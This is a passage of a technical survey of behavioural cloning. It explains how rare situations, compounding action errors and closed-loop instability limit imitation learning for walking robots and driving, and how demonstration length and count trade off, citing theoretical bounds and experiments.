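The exponent a has to be measured on the task itself. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a dataset of difficult scenes from the driverless-car company Waymo, reports that an automatic search kept 0.1% of the miles driven and that manual review reduced this to 0.03%. These figures give the size of one part of the tail but not the exponent. Estimating a requires the frequencies of many different situations, usually on a rank-frequency plot, where a power law on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −a. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous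 driving* (2026) uses such plots to choose rare scenarios for a driving dataset, with a cut-off at 80% of the cumulative frequency.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits exponents that vary substantially between datasets, but these describe variation in how vehicles move, not how often each type of situation occurs, so they can't be used for a. A simpler way to estimate a is to compute the Good–Turing estimate on growing subsets of the demonstrations. If it falls from 9.4% at 1,000 demonstrations to 4.4% at 10,000, the log–log slope is about −1/3 and a is about 1.5.

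A heavy tail of rare situations also limits the usual way of improving a system, which is to run it, wait for a failure and fix the cause. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that this process could fail for driverless cars if the surprises they meet are heavy-tailed. Each fix handles one rare situation, and the next failure probably comes from a different one.

For a single known situation that occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n demonstrations all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% at n ≈ 3/p. A situation that occurs in one run in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 demonstrations to capture at least once with 95% confidence, and about 9,200 to capture at least five times.

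### Under-represented situations and the curse of rarity

One example of a rare situation may not be enough. A single recording of braking on ice shows what to do at one speed and on one slope, and it is a tiny part of the training data. If an imitator needs five examples of each situation, the uncovered share in the table's a = 2 column is about 2.5 times larger, or 1.7% instead of 0.69% after 10,000 demonstrations. The share still falls at the same proportional rate as demonstrations are added.

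Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain them. Training repeatedly estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights, by averaging over a sample of the data. Liu and Feng divide the data into critical events, which supply all the useful signal, and ordinary events, whose gradients average to zero and so add only noise. If individual gradients are about equally large in both groups and critical events make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the ordinary events' gradients set to zero, or at least a million times for ρ = 10^(−6).

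The critical events in this argument include near misses as well as vehicle crashes. Liu and Feng point out that training needs both, and that much of a recording that ends in a crash may contain nothing critical.

The argument is mainly about policy gradients, which reinforcement learning uses to increase reward, although its notation also allows for a supervised loss. It applies only partly to cloning. An imitator learns to walk from ordinary events, so the gradients from those events do not average to zero at the start of training. Their average approaches zero once the network fits those events, and if the expert is deterministic, most of their noise disappears too. The rare examples then contribute a small average gradient and most of the remaining variance.

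Suppose that one demonstration in 1,000 contains ice, for 20 of its 1,000 steps. Ice then accounts for 20 state-action pairs in a million, and a training batch of 256 random pairs includes one of them about once in 195 batches. If only these pairs still have a gradient, its standard deviation across all pairs is more than 200 times its mean. A squared error of 1 on every ice pair raises the average loss by 0.00002, as much as an error of 0.0045 on every pair in the dataset. A network with limited capacity, or one that stops training early, may therefore reduce the loss more by refining its predictions on ordinary steps than by learning what to do on ice.

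Cloning reduces the problem in two ways. Each recorded pair gives the right action directly, whereas reinforcement learning must infer from rewards whether an action was good. Training also passes over the same recordings many times, which averages out much of the sampling noise, and a large network can eventually fit even a single example. For cloning, the curse of rarity is therefore better understood as making learning slow and uneven than as limiting what can be learned from the data.

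*Mining the Long Tail* (2025), a study of driving planners, provides some evidence that useful rare examples are wasted. The planners collided and left the road far less often when training gave more weight to selected samples than when it sampled uniformly. Weights based on the model's uncertainty or on the rarity of the expert's action improved safety more than weights based on hand-written rules. The planners learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards as well as recordings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to cloning.

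### Why a better expert leaves more states unvisited

States that the expert almost never visits add almost nothing to the missing mass, so the Good–Turing estimate can be zero even when the imitator still falls. This is not a problem in Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, because an imitator that copies the recorded actions exactly can leave the expert's path only after meeting an unseen state. With continuous actions, the imitator makes a small error at almost every step and may drift off the path even in ordinary situations.

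*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some tasks and a broad class of imitators, the error during a run is exponentially larger in the horizon H than the error on the expert's states, even though the expert is smooth, stable and deterministic.

A skilled expert's recordings can contain extremely few recoveries. Suppose that a walker's torso tilt follows a bell curve centred on upright. An unsteady expert with a standard deviation of 4 degrees tilts by more than 10 degrees in about 1.2% of steps, so its recordings contain many recoveries from that angle. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the share falls to about 6 steps in 10 million, and a thousand demonstrations of 1,000 steps each may contain no such tilt. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, no feasible number of recordings would include one.

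Choosing a clumsier expert is a poor solution because the imitator would copy its mistakes along with its recoveries. Noise injection deliberately disturbs a skilled expert's actions, which can produce recoveries without that loss of skill. Knowing how the environment responds to each action can also help, because the learner can work out a way back to familiar states. In Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis, this knowledge reduces the bound on regret from order |S|H²/n to |S|H^1.5/n or better.

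*RaC* reports that only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large robot dataset, contain any recovery. It also cites a plateau in hanging a T-shirt with two robot arms, where the best specialised policies succeeded only about 75% of the time after more than 5,000 demonstrations. A slow power-law tail could produce a similar plateau, so the 75% figure alone doesn't show that missing recoveries are the cause. The paper's own experiments provide stronger support, because training on recoveries and corrections beat earlier results with a tenth of the data and collection time.

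### Generalisation between situations

Counting distinct states can greatly overstate how much data a neural network needs, because the network responds in similar ways to similar inputs. In the extreme case of the simulated walker, nearly every recorded state occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is close to 100%. Yet cloned walkers come close to the expert's return after a few hundred demonstrations or fewer.

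In the bound based on |Π|, the number of demonstrations needed grows with log|Π|. If the policy class contains every way of choosing between two actions in each of |S| states, log|Π| equals |S| log 2, so this bound gives about the same requirement as one based on the number of states. A class that ties the actions in different states together is smaller and needs less data, provided it still contains the expert.

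In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) assume only that the learner can represent the expert's value function, the expected future reward of each action in each state. They show that this weaker assumption isn't enough, because in the worst case any algorithm that learns from recordings alone needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class.

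Generalisation may reduce the data needed without making the tail of the learning curve steeper. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) trained deep networks on artificial sequences built from nested rules, some much rarer than others. In one experiment, each sequence had four symbols from an alphabet of 25, giving 390,625 possible inputs. Their theory predicts that the error begins its power-law decline after several times 625 examples, because the network can learn the rules separately and combine them. From then on, the error in classifying whole sequences fell with the same exponent as in Hutter's memorising model. But in their analysis of next-symbol prediction, the exponent depended on how the rules were nested, not on how rare they were.

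Neither task is behavioural cloning, but choosing an action from a state resembles classification. This suggests that a power law of rare situations would still hold for a network that generalises, with rare rules replacing rare states. Nobody appears to have tested this on a robot with a known distribution of situations. The test would require a simulator in which the experimenter sets *a* and measures the failure rate over several powers of ten in *n*.

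Generalisation also helps with some rare situations much more than others. A network trained on grey pavement will probably walk correctly on red pavement, because the usual action is still right. On ice it will tend to produce the same action, which is wrong there. A similar problem occurs in off-expert states. At a tilt of 10 degrees the expert might make a strong correction, but the nearest recorded states, at 2 or 3 degrees, need only a weak one.

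## How does a small error in an action end in a fall?

A small error ends in a fall if the robot and its policy together enlarge it step after step until the robot can't recover. Whether this happens depends on how the policy responds when the robot is slightly off the expert's path, and the training loss barely measures that.

### Why exact agreement no longer helps

With real-valued torques, the imitator practically never matches the expert exactly, so the 1/n guarantee only caps the excess failure rate at 100%.

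A better algorithm cannot fix this. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact samples, a learner can predict the value at a new point to within about 1/n, but in the worst case the prediction is exactly right with probability zero. The proof builds the function from more than n cosine waves with random weights. The samples give only n equations for those weights, so the value at a new point can still lie anywhere in a continuous range, and any guess almost surely misses it.

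Rounding the torques to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but the executed torque differs slightly from the expert's. For a deterministic expert in a stable environment, under some smoothness conditions, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* bounds the regret by the same kind of 1/n term as before plus a term for the rounding error. More demonstrations do not reduce the rounding term, which depends on how strongly the environment magnifies small differences. A rounding rule learned from data can do much worse than a fixed grid. In one of the paper's examples, such a rule has a small average error on the expert's states but loses a constant share of the total reward, even though the environment is stable.

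### A multiplier just above or below 1

Let x be a walker's tilt away from the expert's path, in degrees. Suppose that the tilt would grow by 15% per step without correction, and that the expert's action removes 20% of it:

x(next) = 1.15x − 0.20x = 0.95x.

The closed-loop multiplier is 0.95, so any disturbance dies out. If an imitator corrects just as strongly but adds a constant error d at each step, its tilt x follows x(next) = 0.95x + d and settles at d/(1 − 0.95), or 20d. An error of 0.01 degrees per step therefore produces a harmless tilt of 0.2 degrees.

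If the imitator removes only 10% of the tilt, the multiplier becomes 1.05, and an initial tilt grows about 130-fold in 100 steps and 17,000-fold in 200. After 200 steps, a tilt of 0.001 degrees has become about 17 degrees.

The difference may be hard to see in the recordings. If the expert's tilts are typically about 0.01 degrees, removing 10% of the tilt instead of 20% changes the action by only about 0.001 degrees. This imitator falls even though that error is a tenth of the constant error in the harmless case.

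A smaller initial error delays such a fall but doesn't prevent it. At a multiplier of 1.05, a tilt grows from 0.001 to 10 degrees in about 189 steps. From 0.0001 degrees, it takes about 236 steps, so making the initial error ten times smaller adds only about 47 steps. More data helps far more if it corrects the imitator's response to tilt and brings the multiplier below 1.

### Stability as a formula

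Control theory extends this idea to many dimensions through incremental input-to-state stability. Imagine running one system twice, with different starting states and different actions. The system is stable in this sense if small differences in the start and the actions keep the two runs close together, and if the effect of each difference fades with time. Zhang and colleagues use an exponential version:

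‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ Cρ^(t−1) ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖,

where x_t and x′_t are the two states at step t, u_k and u′_k are the actions, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The constant C is at least 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If the starting states are equal and the actions never differ by more than d, the states never differ by more than Cd/(1 − ρ). With C = 1 and ρ = 0.95, this is the 20d of the tilt example.

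An environment is open-loop stable if the inequality holds for actions fixed in advance. A policy and an environment are together closed-loop stable if the inequality holds while the policy reacts to the state, where u now stands for disturbances added to the policy's actions. The tilting walker is open-loop unstable because its tilt grows by 15% without correction, but the expert makes it closed-loop stable.

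If the imitator's own closed loop is stable, compounding error is limited. Simchowitz and colleagues show that its extra cost is then at most

(2 + L) × C/(1 − ρ) × on-expert error,

where L is the most that the imitator's action can change per unit change in the state. They measure on-expert error here as the average distance between the two actions, summed over the run. The multiplier in front of the error does not depend on H. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) establishes an equivalence between this kind of stability and the regularity of value functions when an adversary may choose the reward. In a stable system, then, a small change of state cannot abruptly change the expected future reward.

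Engineers can often assume that the expert's closed loop is stable, but the imitator's loop may still be unstable. In the tilt example, the imitator's weaker correction acts like a disturbance of 0.1x on the expert's loop. The disturbance grows with the tilt, so the expert's ability to absorb a bounded disturbance does not help.

### Exponential error in a stable environment

A stable environment does not solve the problem either. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the environment is open-loop stable and the expert makes it closed-loop stable. The environment and the expert are both smooth and deterministic. They consider "simple" imitators, whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. These include smooth networks that output a single action and those that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

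In these tasks, a suitable algorithm can bring the on-expert error down to order ε_n = n^(−s/k). Here k is the number of dimensions in the part of the task that is hard to learn, and s describes how smooth that part is. But for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, at least one task in the family has an expected extra cost of at least

constant × min{1.05^H × ε_n, 1/(ML²)},

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the imitator's average action. The second term is a cap, which the error reaches in a long enough run. With s = 2 and k = 4, ε_n falls as 1/√n. Below the cap, 47 extra steps then raise the bound tenfold, and bringing it back down takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

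The result holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, including for inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment and even for offline reinforcement learning with access to the reward. A companion theorem shows that the large errors occur with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, so failure is common for simple policies in these tasks.

### Two environments that the recordings cannot distinguish

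The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert. The recordings contain deviations in one direction, say forward, but none sideways. Both environments and both experts behave identically on everything recorded, so the imitator cannot learn from the recordings how to correct a sideways error.

The table shows the factor that multiplies a sideways error at each step if the imitator copies the expert's forward behaviour. A negative factor means the error also switches sides. The values follow from the paper's matrices with their instability parameter set to 1/4.

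| Imitator's sideways correction | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as expert 1 | 0 | −2.19 |
| The same as expert 2 | 2.19 | 0 |
| None | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| Best compromise | 1.09 | −1.09 |

Each expert removes a sideways error in one step in its own environment but would more than double it in the other environment. With even the best compromise between the two experts, the error grows by 9% per step in both environments.

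Both environments are nevertheless stable if the robot does nothing. In environment 1, a sideways error causes a forward deviation, which then pushes the robot back sideways. The expert's forward corrections cancel that push, so an imitator that copies them removes the environment's natural protection against sideways errors. The expert doesn't need that protection because it corrects sideways errors itself.

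Half of the runs begin in a separate region, where the right action is a complicated function that the imitator can only estimate. The expert leaves this region with no sideways error, but the imitator leaves it with an initial sideways error of about ε_n. The other runs start with forward deviations, so an imitator that ignores the expert's forward corrections has a large error in those runs.

The problem is difficult because the environment is unknown. An engineer who knew which of the two environments it was could restrict the search to policies that stabilise it.

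### Policies that escape the bound

More complicated policies can avoid exponential growth in these tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single error x that the environment multiplies by +r or −r, where r is greater than 1 and the sign is unknown. If r = 1.05, a policy that alternates between the actions −1.05x and +1.05x removes the error within two steps, whichever sign is correct.

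A policy can also choose between the two actions at random. At each step, it removes the error with probability one half and otherwise multiplies it by 2.1. If the error starts at a thousandth of the size that causes a fall, the policy falls only if it picks the wrong action ten times in a row, which happens in about one run in 1,000. If the error instead grew by a steady 5% per step, every run of 142 steps or more would end in a fall. The random policy nearly always recovers, but when it does fall, it falls after only ten steps.

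A further theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues covers a broad class of smooth random policies in the original family of tasks. The error still grows exponentially, but only up to a limit that shrinks as n increases, although more slowly than ε_n. The lower bound also comes from very unlikely events. Of the paper's results, this one comes closest to describing a policy that performs well on average and fails rarely.

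*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* shows that an imitator with a random policy has regret at most of order H times the total action error, if the expert's runs are stable and the probabilities of the imitator's actions change gradually with the state. A deterministic policy practically never meets the second condition, because even a tiny change in its action moves all the probability to a new value. Adding noise to the imitator's actions can satisfy it, but when the expert is deterministic, the noise itself counts as action error.

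No choice of policy helps in the worst case if the environment is open-loop unstable. For these tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of

constant × min{2^H × ε_n, 1}

for every algorithm that learns only from expert recordings, including those whose policies have memory or use arbitrary randomness. The expert still makes the environment closed-loop stable. The theorem requires H to be at most ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state dimensions. A horizon of 1,000 steps therefore needs at least 61 dimensions. With the 17 numbers of the Walker2d state, the theorem covers only about four steps, so it does not prove that cloning a walker must fail in this way.

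### Why spread-out data helps

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the execution error of plain cloning can grow linearly with H instead of exponentially, even if the environment is open-loop unstable. They assume that the expert makes the environment closed-loop stable, that both policies are smooth, and that the expert's states have a sufficiently smooth and spread-out probability density. Once the on-expert error is small enough, the execution error is at most of order H times the on-expert error, plus a term for poorly covered states.

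Spread helps because it reveals the slope of the expert's response as well as its value. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a simple bound for policies that are linear in the state, up to a constant offset:

error in the slope ≤ training error / √λ₀.

The training error is the root-mean-square action error on the expert's trajectories, and √λ₀ is at most the standard deviation of the expert's states in the direction where they vary least. In the tilt example, suppose the training error is 0.001 degrees. If the expert's tilts have a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the slope may be wrong by 0.1, which is enough to turn a multiplier of 0.95 into 1.05. If the standard deviation is 1 degree, the slope error is at most 0.001 and the multiplier is at most 0.951.

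A good expert tends to remove this spread. With a multiplier of 0.95, a 1-degree spread in starting tilt shrinks to 0.006 degrees after 100 steps. The later part of each recording then contains almost no information about recovery, unless new disturbances occur, as with noise injection.

### A simulation of the worst case

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several imitators on a four-dimensional version of their stable construction, using 8,192 demonstrations. The expert always stays at zero in one direction, so they scored each imitator by its largest distance from zero in that direction. They tested runs of 2 to 32 steps from 80 starting states, spread over five training seeds.

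Ordinary cloning with squared error showed strong compounding error. During training, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in rollouts rose.

Diffusion policies did better. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in several stages, so its randomness can vary with the state. Action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions and executes them without observing the state in between, reduced the error further. The researchers tried chunks of 4 and 8 actions and found no exponential growth in the error. They attribute this to the open-loop stability of the environment, which lets errors fade while a chunk runs.

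One control replaced the learned policy with random actions, and another applied no actions. Both had larger errors than the learned policies at first, but their errors did not accumulate, and they performed better in longer runs. Feedback from the imitator therefore made an otherwise stable environment unstable. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can produce the failure described in the theorem, though only in short runs on a task designed for that purpose.

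### Why only some runs end in a fall

An error causes a fall only if it grows beyond the run's margin, the largest deviation from which the robot can still recover. Both the error's growth and the margin vary from run to run, for example with when in the stride the error occurs.

Errors can also grow quickly without causing a fall. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured this growth in a simulated walker from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of standard test problems, using policies trained by reinforcement learning rather than cloning. The paper estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a tiny separation between two runs grows. Over t steps, the separation grows by a factor of about e^(λt).

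Walking policies trained with the Dreamer V3 algorithm had an average return of 949 out of 1,000 and a λ of 0.161. The separation between two runs therefore doubles about every 4.3 steps, growing from 0.0001 to about 1 in 57 steps. The separation does not grow indefinitely, because the runs stay within a limited region of states. Two runs can thus be far apart while both walkers stay upright, perhaps at different points in their stride.

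Incremental stability is stricter than walking needs, because it requires runs to stay close together, while a walker only has to stay upright. Rapid divergence is still a risk. With one trained walker, Young and Pugeault found that changing the initial torso angle by at most 0.0005 degrees caused significant variation in the total reward. The walker's reward can also change abruptly with small changes to the policy, which matters because training leaves noise in the policy.

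Average return is a poor measure of how quickly errors grow. Young and Pugeault added a training penalty on divergence for a standing-still task, which reduced the error growth rate λ from 0.169 to 0.065. The time for an error to double rose from about 4 steps to 11, while the average return changed only from 973 to 962.

### An illustrative model of rare failures

A simple model shows how amplification could affect the learning curve. It is an illustration, not a theorem or a fit to data. Let e be the typical size of the imitator's action errors, G the amplification in a particular run, and m the margin. The run fails if

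G × e > m.

Suppose that large amplifications follow a power law, so that the probability of G exceeding g is approximately c × g^(−b). The failure probability is then about c × (e/m)^b. Zhang and colleagues consider squared on-expert errors that fall as n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The typical error e then falls as n^(−α/2), which gives

failure probability ∝ n^(−αb/2).

The next table shows how many times as many demonstrations a tenfold reduction in failures takes.

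| Squared on-expert error | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/n (α = 1) | 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Falls as 1/√n (α = 0.5) | 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |

The amplification of the policy that chose its corrections at random follows such a power law. It exceeds g with a probability of roughly g^(−0.93), so b is about 0.93. With α = 1, reducing this policy's failures tenfold would take about 140 times as many demonstrations.

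The same formula holds if the amplification is fixed and the margin varies, provided the probability of a margin smaller than x is proportional to x^b. If very small margins are about as common as slightly larger ones, b is 1.

Other distributions give different curves. If no run can amplify an error by more than a fixed factor and the margin never falls below some minimum, these failures stop completely once e is small enough. If large amplifications become exponentially rare, the failure probability eventually falls faster than any power of n.

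The model assumes that the distribution of G stays the same as n increases. Additional data may also correct the imitator's slopes and reduce the amplification, and the failure rate would then drop faster than the formula predicts. An engineer could not identify the cause of the failures from a measured 1/n curve, because both situations missing from the demonstrations and this model with α = 1 and b = 2 can produce it. The engineer would have to examine the failed runs to see whether they began in an unfamiliar situation or with a small error that grew.

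### How far the worst case applies

The lower bounds rule out a guarantee for every smooth and stable task, but practical tasks may not behave like the constructed ones. Robot arms often have some protection. As Zhang and colleagues point out, many policies output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards it. This makes the system that the policy controls open-loop stable.

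The low-level controller is usually a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which behaves like a spring with a damper. *Tune to Learn* (2026) shows that a stiffer spring turns the same mistake into a larger force, while stronger damping makes the resulting position error fade faster. In its experiments, policies with a higher training loss often performed better in closed loop, because their controllers suppressed more of the error. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) extends the analysis to runs of finite length.

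*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much compounding error matters in a simulated furniture task, in which a robot arm picks up a table leg, inserts it into the table top and screws it in. The expert was a deterministic script that used only the current and previous states, and the imitator could see both. If compounding error were severe, the imitator should have done better by executing several actions before observing the state again.

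With 100 demonstrations, taking four actions at a time worked best. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the preference only slightly towards looking more often. Three rounds of training on expert corrections, with 40 corrections per round, also had only a slight effect. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error can be substantial when data is scarce but matters less once the demonstrations cover the task moderately well.

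Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also find that compounding error is only one of several causes of poor performance. On 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, a policy that chose each action from an observation several steps old succeeded as often as action chunking. They attribute part of the benefit to human demonstrators acting on more than what is currently visible.

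The evidence is not entirely consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking still helped in a tool-hanging task with a deterministic expert and full information about the state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little training data. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that removing its failed runs may have made the remaining demonstrations harder to imitate from the current state alone.

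We can learn little about very rare failures from these experiments. The best policy that Zeng and colleagues trained on the furniture task succeeded in 93.2% of runs, so a mechanism that causes one failure in 1,000 would hardly have changed their results. The experiments also used robot arms, whose controllers hold a position even when the policy does nothing. A walking robot has less protection, since holding its joints still mid-stride will usually not keep it upright.

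## Do longer demonstrations help or hurt?

Lengthening demonstrations probably helps less than adding new ones. Most experiments use the same horizon H for demonstrations and test runs. When H increases, each demonstration supplies more recorded steps, but each test run also has more steps at which the imitator can go wrong, and small errors have more time to grow.

### One mistake and the rest of the run

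*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical analysis. If a task has H steps worth up to one point each, and an imitator differs from a deterministic expert with average probability e on the states the expert visits, then the imitator's regret is at most of order eH², and never more than H.

Rajaraman and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Suppose the imitator errs with probability e at every step and earns nothing after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H − t + 1 points. The expected loss is therefore

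Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1) ≤ eH²,

where the sum runs over all H steps. The next table shows the result for e = 0.0001.

| Steps in a run | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected loss, in points | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3,679 | 10,000 |

When a run lengthens from 100 to 1,000 steps, the chance of a mistake grows about tenfold and the loss about a hundredfold. If every mistake causes a fall, the failure probability grows only in proportion to the run length, H. The loss grows with H² because a longer run also has more points to lose.

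At 1,000 steps, the bound is about twice the expected loss, because mistakes spread evenly over a run leave about half of it intact on average. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with three states that reaches the bound exactly. The expert leaves the first state at once and spends the rest of the run in the second. With probability eH, the imitator makes a mistake at the first step and enters the third state, where it acts wrongly until the end. With e = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, it loses all 1,000 points in 10% of runs, or 100 points on average. Its average error on the expert's states is only 0.0001, because the first step is a thousandth of each demonstration. The expert could return from the third state in one step, but it never visits that state in its demonstrations.

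Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves this task perfectly after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how much a given error rate can hurt performance, but not that long tasks need more data.

The assumption that the imitator never recovers is also pessimistic. If the imitator returned to the expert's path 20 steps after each mistake, the expected loss over 1,000 steps would be about 2 points instead of 48.

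### When the extra factor of H disappears

As explained earlier, analysing whole trajectories removes one factor of H if the imitator uses the same policy at every step. What it learns at step 10 then also applies at step 500. If each step has its own policy, a demonstration gives each policy only one example, and a longer demonstration only adds more policies to train. The table, based on results by Foster and colleagues, shows how the number of demonstrations guaranteed to be enough grows with H when the expert is deterministic.

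| What should stay below a fixed limit | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Excess failure rate | Does not depend on H | Grows as H |
| Regret at one point per step | Grows as H | Grows as H² |

If a controller could choose a policy separately at each of 1,000 steps from the earlier class of 2^20, the elementary bound for a 1% failure rate would rise from 1,850 demonstrations to about 1.39 million.

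The factor of H can also return if training ends too early. Foster and colleagues show that an average mismatch of ε per step, left by incomplete training, can lower the total reward by up to RHε, where R is the range of that reward. With log loss, the reduction is only of order Rε, but here ε is the excess loss summed over a whole demonstration, so it already includes the number of steps.

Experts that randomize their actions are another exception. With rewards of one point per step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep regret below a fixed number of points can grow as H², even with a single policy. It grows only as H if no single action can change the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

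*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes a similar difference in a related problem, where the imitator may stop if its environment has changed since training. Applying an existing method separately at each step requires a number of trajectories proportional to H², because the error allowed at each step has to shrink as 1/H. The paper's new method compares the imitator with a few other policies that fit the recordings equally well, and stops the imitator at the first disagreement. Because this method assesses whole trajectories, the number it needs does not depend on H when the total cost of a run is bounded and the size of the policy class is fixed.

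### Experiments with different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon, H, on four tasks. On each task, as in the earlier walker set-up, the imitator had the expert's architecture but new random weights. Its test runs were as long as its demonstrations. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon, which kept longer runs from offering more reward.

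| Task | Regret as H increases |
|---|---|
| Walker2d, 50 to 500 steps | Roughly flat |
| BeamRider, 50 to 500 steps | Falls slightly |
| Car navigation | Rises slightly |
| Bracket completion | Rises |

BeamRider is an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The policy receives the screen as an image and chooses one of nine actions. Foster and colleagues suggest that the policy's regret fell with longer demonstrations because they contain more data in total.

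In the navigation task, a car moves forward one square per step and changes lanes to avoid randomly placed obstacles. It scores one point if it reaches the goal after H steps. In the bracket task, a small language model receives the start of a sequence of round, square and curly brackets. It has to add exactly H symbols, and it scores one point if they close every bracket in the right order.

Foster and colleagues attribute the worse results on these two tasks to a more complex expert. They estimated complexity roughly, by multiplying the norms of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew much more with H for the brackets than for the car, and the results also worsened more for the brackets. For Walker2d and BeamRider, they used the same expert at every horizon.

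The experiments on Walker2d and BeamRider reported only average normalised reward, so they don't show how often rare failures occurred. For the earlier walker with a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling at each step, increasing the episode length H from 50 to 500 raises the failure rate per episode from 0.05% to 0.5%. The average share of reward lost rises only from about 0.025% to 0.25%, which would hardly show on a chart of regret.

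The number of test runs was also small, since each average came from as many runs as there were demonstrations. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, about 61% of 500-run tests would contain no failures.

The car and bracket tasks are different because they reward only success, so their regret is exactly the excess failure rate. That excess rose with H in both tasks, although the tests were too small to measure very low rates.

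### Why a recording of 1,000 steps is not 1,000 samples

A demonstration of H steps would be as useful as H separate examples if every step presented a new, independent situation. But a run might stay in its starting state until the end, as in the two-state example behind the 1/n lower bound, and then the later steps would only repeat the first. Foster and colleagues note that, because of such cases, the guaranteed error per step does not shrink as H grows, even with just two candidate policies.

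The simulated walker is somewhere in between. With a deterministic expert, the only randomness in a run comes from the small offsets at the start. If one stride takes 100 steps, a demonstration of 1,000 steps shows about ten similar strides, and doubling its length adds about ten more. The extra strides can improve the imitator's fit to normal walking, but they include no new starting state or outside push. A chaotic gait, such as the one Young and Pugeault measured, would repeat less exactly and so provide more variety within normal walking.

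Statisticians often describe this dependence by a mixing time τ, the number of steps after which a process's state is almost independent of its past. As a rule of thumb, nH recorded steps count as about nH/τ independent ones. With τ = 200, a demonstration of 1,000 steps would count as about five samples. But if the floor is slippery for the whole run, the dependence never fades, so the demonstration counts as one sample of floors however long it is.

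The next table compares three ways of recording 100,000 steps. For each, it gives the chance that the recordings include no slippery floor and the chance that they include no sudden push. A slippery floor affects 1% of runs from start to finish, while a push has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring at each step.

| Demonstrations | Slippery floor missed | Push missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10,000 steps | 90% | 37% |
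| 100 of 1,000 steps | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 of 100 steps | 0.004% | 37% |

For the same total number of steps, using more, shorter demonstrations therefore reduces the missing mass of conditions that are fixed at the start, but not of events that are equally likely at every step.

### Many short demonstrations or a few long ones

Short demonstrations also have a drawback, because a thousand recordings of 100 time steps each, all starting from rest, show only the first 0.8 seconds of walking.

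Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, analyse this trade-off for linear regression, in which a learner estimates a linear rule from noisy examples. They consider n trajectories of H steps each and a rule with d inputs. If n is at least about d and the trajectories vary enough to reveal the effect of every input, the worst-case squared error is of order d/(nH). This is the same order as for nH independent examples, however strongly the steps depend on one another. If n is less than d, the error can be d/n times larger.

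These rates apply when the test runs are as long as the training trajectories. Tu and colleagues also analyse other test lengths for linear systems in which disturbances may persist but do not grow exponentially. The next table applies their formulas to d = 20 and 100,000 recorded steps. It gives the worst-case error as a multiple of the error with 100,000 independent examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

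| Demonstrations | Test runs as long as the demonstrations | Test runs of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10,000 steps | 2 | 1 |
| 100 of 1,000 steps | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 of 100 steps | 1 | 10 |

When the test is fixed at 1,000 steps, the short demonstrations do worst. The systems start at zero and can drift outwards, so short recordings never include the large states that appear later. Short demonstrations seem to do better in the first column of results, but Tu and colleagues caution that its rows describe different problems, because predicting a longer run is harder.

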